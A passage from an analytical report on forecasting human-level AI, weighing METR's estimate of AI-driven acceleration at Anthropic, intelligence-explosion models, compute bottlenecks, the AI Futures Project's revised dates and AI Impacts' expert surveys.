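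When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier figures are too low, 1.9 is probably too high.

The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the unreleased models raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. They also rule out a reading that the released models alone could support, in which progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old pace. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits them quite well. In that case, part of the year's gain came from a one-time move to a larger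 family of models, and the speed-up that might continue is smaller.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

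Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other AI developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of performance, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing it might not settle the matter, since METR says that much of it has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

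Trust in the 80% therefore depends largely on trust in METR. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. It also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR's openness about this is reassuring but does not replace the missing evidence. The 80% is a judgement that outsiders cannot reproduce, whereas the estimate of 1.9 is at least based on published scores.

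### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Anthropic may have reached a stage that OpenAI went through earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist points out that the industry's pace roughly doubled in 2024 because OpenAI's models began improving faster, around the time of its first reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that speed-up, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such speed-up in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. If AI assistance had doubled the industry's pace again in late 2025, one might expect the frontier to be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company has sped up only once.

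This is a serious alternative, and it fits both the 1.4 for all developers and METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025. It would be harder to accept if Anthropic's progress had kept accelerating as its AI tools improved during 2026, but a roughly straight line fits the scores since the break. But AI could be contributing a lot even if the pace is steady. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so researchers would need more and more help from AI just to maintain the new pace. Both accounts predict a fairly straight line, so we can't tell from the public scores which is right.

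Cotra also estimated the uplift that METR's result would require. For overall progress to double, algorithmic progress has to more than double in speed, and she uses a range of 2 to 3 times. If labour and experimental compute matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. After allowing for ideas having become harder to find, she arrives at about 10 times, with wide uncertainty. This is close to the figure of 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in October.

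Tadepalli, the GovAI researcher who had earlier largely endorsed METR's findings, argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that such numbers are implausible. His own explainer had used an uplift of 7. By the same formula, a company with that uplift would rather lose 91% of its experimental compute than give up its AI models, because the uplift multiplies progress by 7^0.55, or 2.9, and cutting compute to 9% of its former level reduces progress by the same factor. It would also rather dismiss 98% of its researchers. This figure treats a sevenfold speed-up as equal to 49 times as many staff, because adding people who work in parallel helps less than making the same people work faster. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either statement, and his doubt seems justified.

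OpenAI did ask its researchers about such trade-offs. Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. He suspects the wording of the Slack polls encouraged high answers, since people who say they are 12 times as productive might not say they are 1,100% more productive.

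However, the 1.3 is not comparable with the 12. GPT-5.2 was already a capable coding assistant when it came out in December 2025, and OpenAI's question leaves out whatever its researchers had gained from AI by then. If GPT-5.2 made them 1.5 times as productive as working without AI, their total uplift would be about 2. The gain since GPT-5.2 is still fairly close to the right quantity for explaining why progress has sped up since late 2025. The 1.3 also comes from a different company, and researchers may be no better at judging hypothetical trade-offs than at judging their own speed. The survey is good evidence against an uplift of 7 or more, but much weaker evidence for 1.3 in particular.

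Tadepalli's most important objection concerns experimental compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in the compute researchers use to test ideas. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, because each researcher has more experiments worth running. If experimental compute had grown to twice its usual trend, Greenblatt's formula would give 1.24 times faster progress with no change in uplift. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. For example, if labour and compute grow by the same factor, the exponents assign 55% of the gain to labour, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

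Extra experimental compute also makes the required uplift far more believable. Solving Greenblatt's formula for *U* gives the following:

| Speed-up of overall progress | Uplift needed if experimental compute stayed on trend | Uplift needed if it reached twice its trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× (all developers' models) | 2.4× | 1.3× |
| 1.9× (Anthropic's models) | 4.7× | 2.7× |
| 2.8× (top of METR's interval) | 10.8× | 6.1× |

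These figures would be somewhat higher if they accounted for ideas getting harder to find. An uplift of 2 to 3 is still consistent with a large part of the evidence. It is close to Kwa's estimate from code output and to the average in METR's survey, and combined with extra compute it is enough to produce METR's central result. The staff's figure of 12 is implausible, and it isn't needed to explain that result. If the true speed-up was only 1.4, even the uplift implied by OpenAI's survey would be enough to produce it.

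No one outside Anthropic knows whether its experimental compute grew that much. Tadepalli infers it from what Anthropic ought to have done, but a company can't always get chips when it wants them, and diverting them from customers or training runs leaves fewer for those uses. Money was probably not the main obstacle, since Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put the growth of Anthropic's revenue at about tenfold a year. If Anthropic's experimental compute did reach twice its trend, AI would still account for 63% of the faster algorithmic progress according to the second row of the table, but only 34% according to the first.

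The answer also depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic moved chips to research only because AI had made its researchers more productive, it is reasonable to credit AI with both the extra output and the extra experiments, since neither would have existed without it. METR's 80% is easier to defend on this reading. It is better to keep the two separate when predicting what happens next, because better models could raise the uplift again next year, but the company would need still more chips to get the same benefit, and a limit on chips would slow it down.

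Google DeepMind's recovery is weaker evidence against a large contribution from AI. Tadepalli had considered the company out of the race, partly because he assumed that better internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. Its Gemini 4 models then did very well on benchmarks, although Google's published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. However, catching up is easier than leading, and it isn't possible to tell from released models how much better each company's internal ones are. Google's success makes it less likely that AI assistance has already put one company too far ahead for its rivals to catch up, but it doesn't show how much that assistance has sped up Anthropic's work.

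## How trends are turned into dates for human-level AI

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, produced the best-known early model for turning trends into a date. Her "biological anchors" method uses comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. It then projects how much effective compute developers will be able to afford each year as chips get cheaper, algorithms improve and budgets grow. The forecast date is when they can afford the required amount. For example, if the training run would take 10^32 FLOP with present methods and developers can afford 10^26, they are six factors of ten short. If the effective compute they can afford grows tenfold every two years, they will get there in 12 years.

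Cotra was very unsure how much compute was required, so she spread her estimate over many orders of magnitude. This gave a 10% chance of such an AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She later moved the median to about 2040, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*.

Her model left out how AI would speed up AI research. Tom Davidson added this in a later version. He expected it to take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and less than another year to reach significantly superhuman AI. Much of the disagreement about dates is now about how strong this feedback is.

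### When faster research compounds

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. This could happen without new hardware, because better software would let a company run more automated researchers on the chips it already has, and those researchers would improve the software further. But each improvement uses up some of the easier ideas, so the next one takes more work.

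The usual formula for this comes from the economics of innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*A* is software efficiency and *E* is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing λ by β gives *r*, the returns to research. Each doubling of research input yields *r* doublings of software efficiency.

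Suppose that AI does all the research, the stock of chips is fixed, and twice as many researchers do twice as much work in a month. Every doubling of efficiency then doubles the number of automated researchers, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work. If *r* is 1.4, that is 1.64 times as much work for twice as many researchers, so the next doubling takes 82% as long. If *r* is 0.7, it is 2.69 times as much work, and the next doubling takes 35% longer. With a first doubling of six months, the rounds go as follows:

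| Doubling of efficiency | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 8.1 | 6 | 4.9 |
| Third | 10.9 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Fourth | 14.6 | 6 | 3.3 |
| Fifth | 19.7 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Sixth | 26.5 | 6 | 2.2 |
| All six (a 64-fold gain) | 86 months | 36 months | 23 months |

At *r* = 0.7, software still becomes 64 times as efficient, but this takes seven years instead of two, and progress keeps slowing. At *r* = 1.4, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than three years, which is absurd. *r* must fall below 1 at some point because software will approach physical limits, though nobody knows how far away they are.

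The time each trip around the loop takes may matter sooner. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth cannot reach infinity by a finite date unless this time rapidly shrinks towards zero. Frontier training runs can take three months or more. If every generation took three months but the gains grew from 2 times to 4 times to 16 times, progress would be faster than exponential but still finite at every date. Companies can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, but it is unclear how far that can go.

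Chan and colleagues calculated how fast an explosion might be, using average published estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe, and Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated effort among the frictions that would slow an explosion. With λ at 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold rise would still take only about 23 months. Both calculations assume that *r* stays constant and that no other bottleneck appears.

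### How large the returns are

The estimates of λ and β come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which measures research input by the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models (1.07 to 3.21) is entirely above 1, but the intervals for the other two fields (0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71) extend well below 1.

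Counting papers is a crude measure, since language models have borrowed important ideas from computer vision and many people who train models never publish. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method based on OpenAI's growth since late 2022. They divide the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research inputs, where compute counts for two thirds and staff for one third. In logarithmic terms, efficiency grew by 1.1 a year (a factor of 3), compute by 1.3 and staff by 0.85. So

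*r* = 1.1/(0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

This value of *r* is just below the threshold. The other central estimate of algorithmic progress, in which efficiency improves sixfold a year instead of threefold, would give an *r* of 1.56, so uncertainty about past progress is enough to move *r* across the threshold. OpenAI also benefits from outside research, whose inputs have probably grown more slowly than its own, and including them would raise *r*. But some past gains came from using inventions such as the Transformer at ever larger scale. Those gains would be smaller with a fixed stock of chips, so the historical estimate is too high for that case.

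It is also unclear what should count as a researcher. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that a model produces about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. Once AI reached expert level at similar running costs, the company would have the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. But mediocre researchers, however many there are, may never equal one excellent one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard formula implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than he does, which is implausible.

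Tadepalli's model separates efficiency, the research that AI does per unit of compute, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improved, the tasks that still need people would delay the rest, and if only capability improved, the same chips would have to cover more tasks and would do less of each. Both kinds of improvement need returns above 1, and the lower return determines the pace.

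He estimated the growth of capability from METR's time horizons and data on how long research tasks take people. His estimated returns are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations overall, including 85% of the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress and none of the fifth with the slowest. The 49% is probably too high as an overall forecast, because the model covers only the compute that runs automated researchers and leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training.

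Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assess the same condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that makes research about 3.3 times as productive each year, compared with about 7 times at the threshold. By this rough calculation, the feedback was not yet strong enough in September 2026, but Cunningham and colleagues think it has been getting stronger and may cross the threshold soon. If engineers exaggerate how much AI helps them, the true gain is further below the threshold.

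### Whether compute for experiments would hold progress back

All these estimates look less favourable to an explosion if researchers also need more compute to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill consider the case in which research output depends two thirds on compute and one third on labour. If compute is fixed and only labour grows, *r* must be multiplied by one third. Their highest central estimate then drops from 1.9 to about 0.6, so the feedback fades.

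That calculation assumes that labour can partly replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily it can in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution, between compute and labour, whereas Kwa's calculation used it for code and other work. If σ is above 1, the ordinary test of *r* applies. If it is below 1, a lack of compute eventually stops extra labour from helping. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could have started one alone. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

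Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and looked at how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond by buying far more compute per employee, the two are good substitutes. This gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, well above 1. In a second version, they assumed that useful experiments have to be close in size to the company's best models. Frontier models had grown so fast that each such experiment had become more expensive relative to wages, despite cheaper chips. The second estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that additional researchers are useless without additional experiments.

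Neither result is very reliable. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. An error in the assumed ratio would affect the results only if the true ratio changed over the years. The second version is particularly vulnerable to such a change, because a fixed ratio there amounts to assuming that a company could always run the same number of frontier-sized experiments.

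Even if labour and compute are poor substitutes, adding labour may still raise research output a lot, depending on how short of compute the company is today. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, unlimited labour could raise output to only 1.5 times its current level if compute now has a weight of two thirds, but to 10 times if it has a weight of one tenth. Research could therefore speed up a lot before the compute bottleneck takes full effect, although the speed-up would not sustain itself.

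Scaling laws already help researchers learn from small experiments, and more research might improve the laws' predictions. But small experiments would have undervalued the Transformer. Davidson accepts that inventions whose value depends on scale make an intelligence explosion less likely, but thinks the effect is slight if companies compare their methods every few months.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on forecasting at Epoch AI before founding a company that aims to automate all work, are much more sceptical. In the podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they put AGI in 2045 or later and consider an intelligence explosion implausible. They still expect AI to make the economy double in size every year or two, but they don't think this growth depends on a company's automated researchers improving themselves in a data centre.

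Better data could narrow this disagreement. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve their algorithms. Testing whether those improvements work at the frontier would take a frontier-sized training run, which only a few companies can afford.

### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The AI Futures Project's model simulates the feedback month by month instead of testing whether it passes a single threshold. It starts by estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) would need. Until August 2026, the forecasters based this estimate on METR's time horizon. They chose the length of task an AC should be able to complete, then worked out how much effective compute it would take to reach that length.

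Nobody knows how long a time horizon an Automated Coder (AC) would need, and perhaps no finite horizon is enough. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone moves the forecast date for AC about six months earlier. Forecasters also disagree strongly about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute increases.

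In August Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and one, which they prefer, based on coding uplift. A simplified version of the uplift method assumes that the gain over unaided work, which is uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a gain that doubles every 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for AC. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts AC in May 2028.

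The inputs are uncertain enough to move this date by years. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. After a correction for an unusually strong model, that suggests a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Using this figure instead of 5 months gives a date of November 2027. But Kokotajlo's lower bound for current uplift is 1.04, the bottom of the range from a METR study that probably understated uplift. Starting from 1.04 with a doubling time of 5 months gives a date of spring 2030 for AC.

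In the full model, AI starts to speed up research before it reaches AC. Each improvement in coding lets the company get more research done with its experimental compute, which raises software efficiency and therefore effective compute. More effective compute then lets AI automate more of the coding. Once AI does all the coding, choosing and interpreting experiments becomes the main limit. AI's research taste also improves with effective compute, and when it surpasses that of the best human researchers, the AI counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The simulation then continues to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

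Since August, the forecasting model has also simulated the training of each new leading AI model, because a better algorithm does not make an AI more capable until the company trains a model with it. This makes very fast jumps less likely. The forecasters run the simulation many times with different parameter values to get a probability distribution, then adjust it for considerations the forecasting model leaves out.

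### How its authors have moved their dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario that describes the most likely year rather than the median. In the summary given in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, become good enough to accelerate AI research substantially in 2027, pass the human level around the middle of that year and reach superintelligence by early 2028. The scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gave a median of about one year from there to superintelligence, with no growth in training compute.

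In December 2025 the group replaced the separate models behind the scenario with the present one. Its dates for full automation of coding were three to five years later. According to the AI Futures Project, much of the change came from expecting less help from AI before coding was fully automated. Over the next eight months the medians for AC came closer again:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median for AC | Main reason for the change |
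|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | The new model expected less early help from AI |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons were growing faster, and coding agents had become much more useful |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |

The forecasters considered the August change small, and they were still very uncertain. Lifland's 80% range for AC ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Kokotajlo's from January 2027 to April 2030. Both used largely the same model, so most of the difference between their forecasts came from the parameters they chose and their wider judgement. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that events had by then moved at about three quarters of the scenario's pace.

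The November revision was much larger. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, based on METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. That was about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months before the revision, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

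All the forecasters now expect SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Lifland's median for AC was 2030, and AC is an easier milestone than SAR, so the change is bigger than it first appears. Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to get a new date:

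| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic staff's reports of their uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

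Chan and colleagues report a very rapid rise in automation at Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision went from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But the agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on Anthropic's data and staff reports over a short period. An error in those data would move several of the dates together.

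One problem with the last method in the table is that a model that gave the observed speed-up a very low probability will produce it only in unusual simulations. These tend to have other extreme features, including AI research taste that already matched a median human researcher's in September 2026. When Lifland and colleagues also required the speed-up in May to have been only 1.2-fold, the dates moved later. The poor prediction in August may mean that AI is improving faster than they thought, or that the model is wrong in a way that makes its later dates unreliable. They investigated several possible faults but reached no firm conclusion.

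The measurement might also be too high. Suppose that evidence like METR's is five times as likely if the true speed-up is at least 1.7 as it is if the speed-up is smaller. A forecaster who started at 4% should then move to about 17%. Reaching 50% would require evidence 24 times as likely. The forecasters can reasonably answer that their 4% was overconfident, since a model with so many uncertain parts should have allowed for more surprises. They also had evidence besides METR's report. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3, and faster growth in experimental compute could explain part of whatever speed-up occurred. Moving the dates earlier was justified, but a median for SAR within about a year seems too confident on this evidence.

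Cotra drew a similar conclusion from the same report. She put researchers' uplift at around 10. If better models keep raising it, the acceleration compounds, and what she calls a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She was discussing 2027 six years after her median forecast had been about 2050.

Suppose that progress now runs at twice its old pace. The next year would bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate if the pace holds steady, but nearly seven years' worth if the pace doubles every four months. The public scores do not yet show which of these paths Anthropic is on.

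### From AI research to every other field

The forecast for TED-AI also depends on a step that METR did not study. Tadepalli points out that the AI Futures Model treats the move from SAR to TED-AI as one more advance in AI research, so faster research automatically brings TED-AI closer. Many people who expect later dates reject that assumption. They can accept everything METR found at Anthropic and still expect progress to stall before AI matches top experts in every field, because they think the necessary data must come from outside AI research.

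Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could happen by distinguishing narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. A company could have AI that is very good at making training more efficient, and gets better at it every month, while its ability to run a business or treat patients improves much more slowly.

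Even the narrow feedback may produce uneven progress. Training a model might involve two processes that each account for half the cost, with AI able to improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper would cut the total cost by 45%, and making it free would cut it by only 50%. Progress would be rapid at first and then stall, unless AI also learned to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can easily check its results, such as in making trained models run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

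Outside AI research, checking a result is often slow or expensive. An AI agent can change a training program, run it and measure the improvement within hours, but in biology it may have to wait for cells to grow. Chan and colleagues note that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress, and that people may struggle to produce useful examples for an AI that is better than they are. Reinforcement learning has replaced some of this data, but it isn't clear how many fields it can cover.

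Davidson thinks data shortages would not stop an intelligence explosion, and he defends this view against his colleague James Tillman in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). One reason is that people become experts with far less data than today's models use, which means much more efficient learning must be possible, and a SAR would be well placed to discover it. This is a good argument that the bottleneck is not permanent, but a much weaker one for 2027, because finding such a method could itself take years. Human experts also get much of their skill from years of practice with real cases, and AI would need either similar cases or a good substitute.

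At the start of 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he argues that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away. Automated research would then produce so much progress in a single year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He changed his mind in large part because of AI's progress in fields where results are easy to verify. That progress is good evidence about AI research, where many results are also easy to verify, but much weaker evidence about fields such as management or law, where they are not.

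Physical limits are another reason to expect later dates. More compute would ease several of the bottlenecks, but Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of power and capital may slow its growth. Chip factories and data centres take years to build, and AI can do little to shorten that until it can speed up construction. A software-driven explosion would avoid this problem, so the early forecasts depend on *r* staying above 1 for long enough without new hardware. If it doesn't, progress would return to roughly the speed at which companies can add chips and collect data. Companies have done both quickly in recent years, so even people who reject the idea of an explosion can expect large changes within decades.

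The need for real-world experiments affects some milestones more than others. TED-AI only has to be better than top experts at cognitive tasks, which include designing a drug trial but not spending years running it. High-level machine intelligence also requires capable and affordable robots. Chan and colleagues add that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology overall, since experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory approval would still take time.

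## What surveys of AI researchers have said since 2016

The forecasting models described so far depend heavily on parameters that a few people choose. AI Impacts has instead asked large numbers of AI researchers for their own forecasts, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 survey, the combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. But when researchers were asked a differently worded question, about full automation of labour, the 50% date was 2116. The surveys are good evidence that researchers' expectations have moved earlier, but the gap between these answers makes them poor evidence for any particular year.

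### Whom AI Impacts asks, and what it asks them

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes how staff recruited participants for the largest of the four surveys. They listed everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading conferences or in one leading journal, and found email addresses for 92% of them. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had covered only two of those conferences. In a pilot, the staff offered payment to 1,003 researchers and none to another 1,003. Based on the response rates, they offered everyone $50. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

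Each respondent saw only some of the questions, which kept the survey to about 15 minutes. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about full automation. The survey assigned these questions at random, so any large difference between the two groups' answers must come from the questions rather than the people.

A second random assignment split respondents by question format. Half got "fixed-probabilities" questions, which ask how many years it will take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got "fixed-years" questions, which ask for the chance that it will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years (or 10, 20 and 50 years for full automation).

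### From three answers to a curve

Grace and colleagues turned each set of three answers into a smooth curve using the gamma distribution, a standard choice for waiting times. It starts at zero, has a long tail to the right, and has two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. The probability density at *t* years is proportional to

*t*^(*k*−1) × e^(−*t*/*θ*)

and the chance that the milestone has arrived by year *t* is the area under this curve up to *t*. A computer looks for the *k* and *θ* that make the squared differences between the respondent's probabilities and the curve's as small as possible.

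Take a respondent who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. These were the median answers to the three fixed-probabilities questions in 2023, according to Adamczewski. The best fit has a shape of about 1.6 and a scale of about 15.5 years:

| Years after the survey | Respondent's answer | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 9.4% |
| 10 | Not asked | 24% |
| 20 | 50% | 50.3% |
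| 40 | Not asked | 82% |
| 50 | 90% | 89.5% |

The curve misses all three answers slightly because a curve with two parameters generally cannot fit three points exactly. But it gives a probability for every year, so an analyst can compare this respondent with someone who answered the fixed-years questions.

The median fixed-years answers for HLMI were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40, whereas the curve above gives 24%, 50% and 82%. The two groups were random halves of the same population, forecasting the same event. Taken separately, the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% year 17 years away (roughly 2040), and the fixed-years group put it 34 years away (roughly 2057). The earlier surveys showed the same effect. Grace and colleagues do not know which type of question gives more accurate answers, so they weight the two equally.

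Finally, the analyst averages the probabilities on all the individual curves for each future year. If the only two respondents were the one in the table and one who gave the median fixed-years answers, the average would be 17% after 10 years, 40% after 20 and 66% after 40. The combined 50% year would fall between the two individual ones, as 2047 falls between 2040 and 2057.

Averaging the years instead would not work, because a few respondents give enormous numbers. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median answer for a 50% chance of full automation was 70 years, while the mean was 784,000 years.

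### How the dates have moved

These are the combined results of the first three surveys:

| Survey | Respondents | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The prediction-market question *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance* takes the 2016 survey's date for full automation from an appendix to the 2023 paper. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave full automation a 10% chance of happening by 2037, slightly later than the corresponding year in the 2016 survey.

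The year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the expected wait shortened from 45 years to about 37. In the 2023 survey, a year later, the wait fell to 24 years. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, though AI Impacts did not ask respondents why they chose their dates.

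This drop is more trustworthy than the dates themselves because the questions were almost identical in both years, so any bias from their wording should be similar in both and mostly cancel out. Even the fixed-years group, which gives later dates, gave an earlier date for HLMI in 2023 than the combined 2022 forecast. As far as Grace and colleagues could tell, inviting authors from six venues instead of two made no notable difference to opinion. Forecasts for the 32 specific tasks in both surveys also moved earlier, but only by one year on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Most of those tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had little room to move earlier.

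AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in late 2024 and released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The rest of the title, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that the forecast dates moved earlier again.

AI Impacts also asked about AI speeding up AI research, which the earliest forecasts depend on. In 2023, 299 respondents judged an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. About 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 24% put it at about even odds and 47% thought it unlikely. Other respondents gave a median 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI arriving, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. Their median estimates for machines vastly better than people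 at every profession were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. So most of these researchers expected very large effects eventually, but not the sudden jump that the AI Futures Project considers likely.

### Two dates for nearly the same event

In every survey, respondents gave a much later date for full automation of labour than for HLMI. The gap was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Machines that can do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the gap should be close to zero, or full automation should even come first.

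The individual answers show how large the contradiction is:

| Question | Median years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Median chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Full automation of labour | 40, 70 and 100 | 0% | 2% | 10% |

Only the HLMI question ruled out a major disruption to science, but that can't explain much of the gap. To bring a 30% chance within 20 years down to 2%, a respondent would have to think such a disruption, for example a war or a collapse in funding, about 93% likely. (This compares medians from two groups, so it is only a rough check.)

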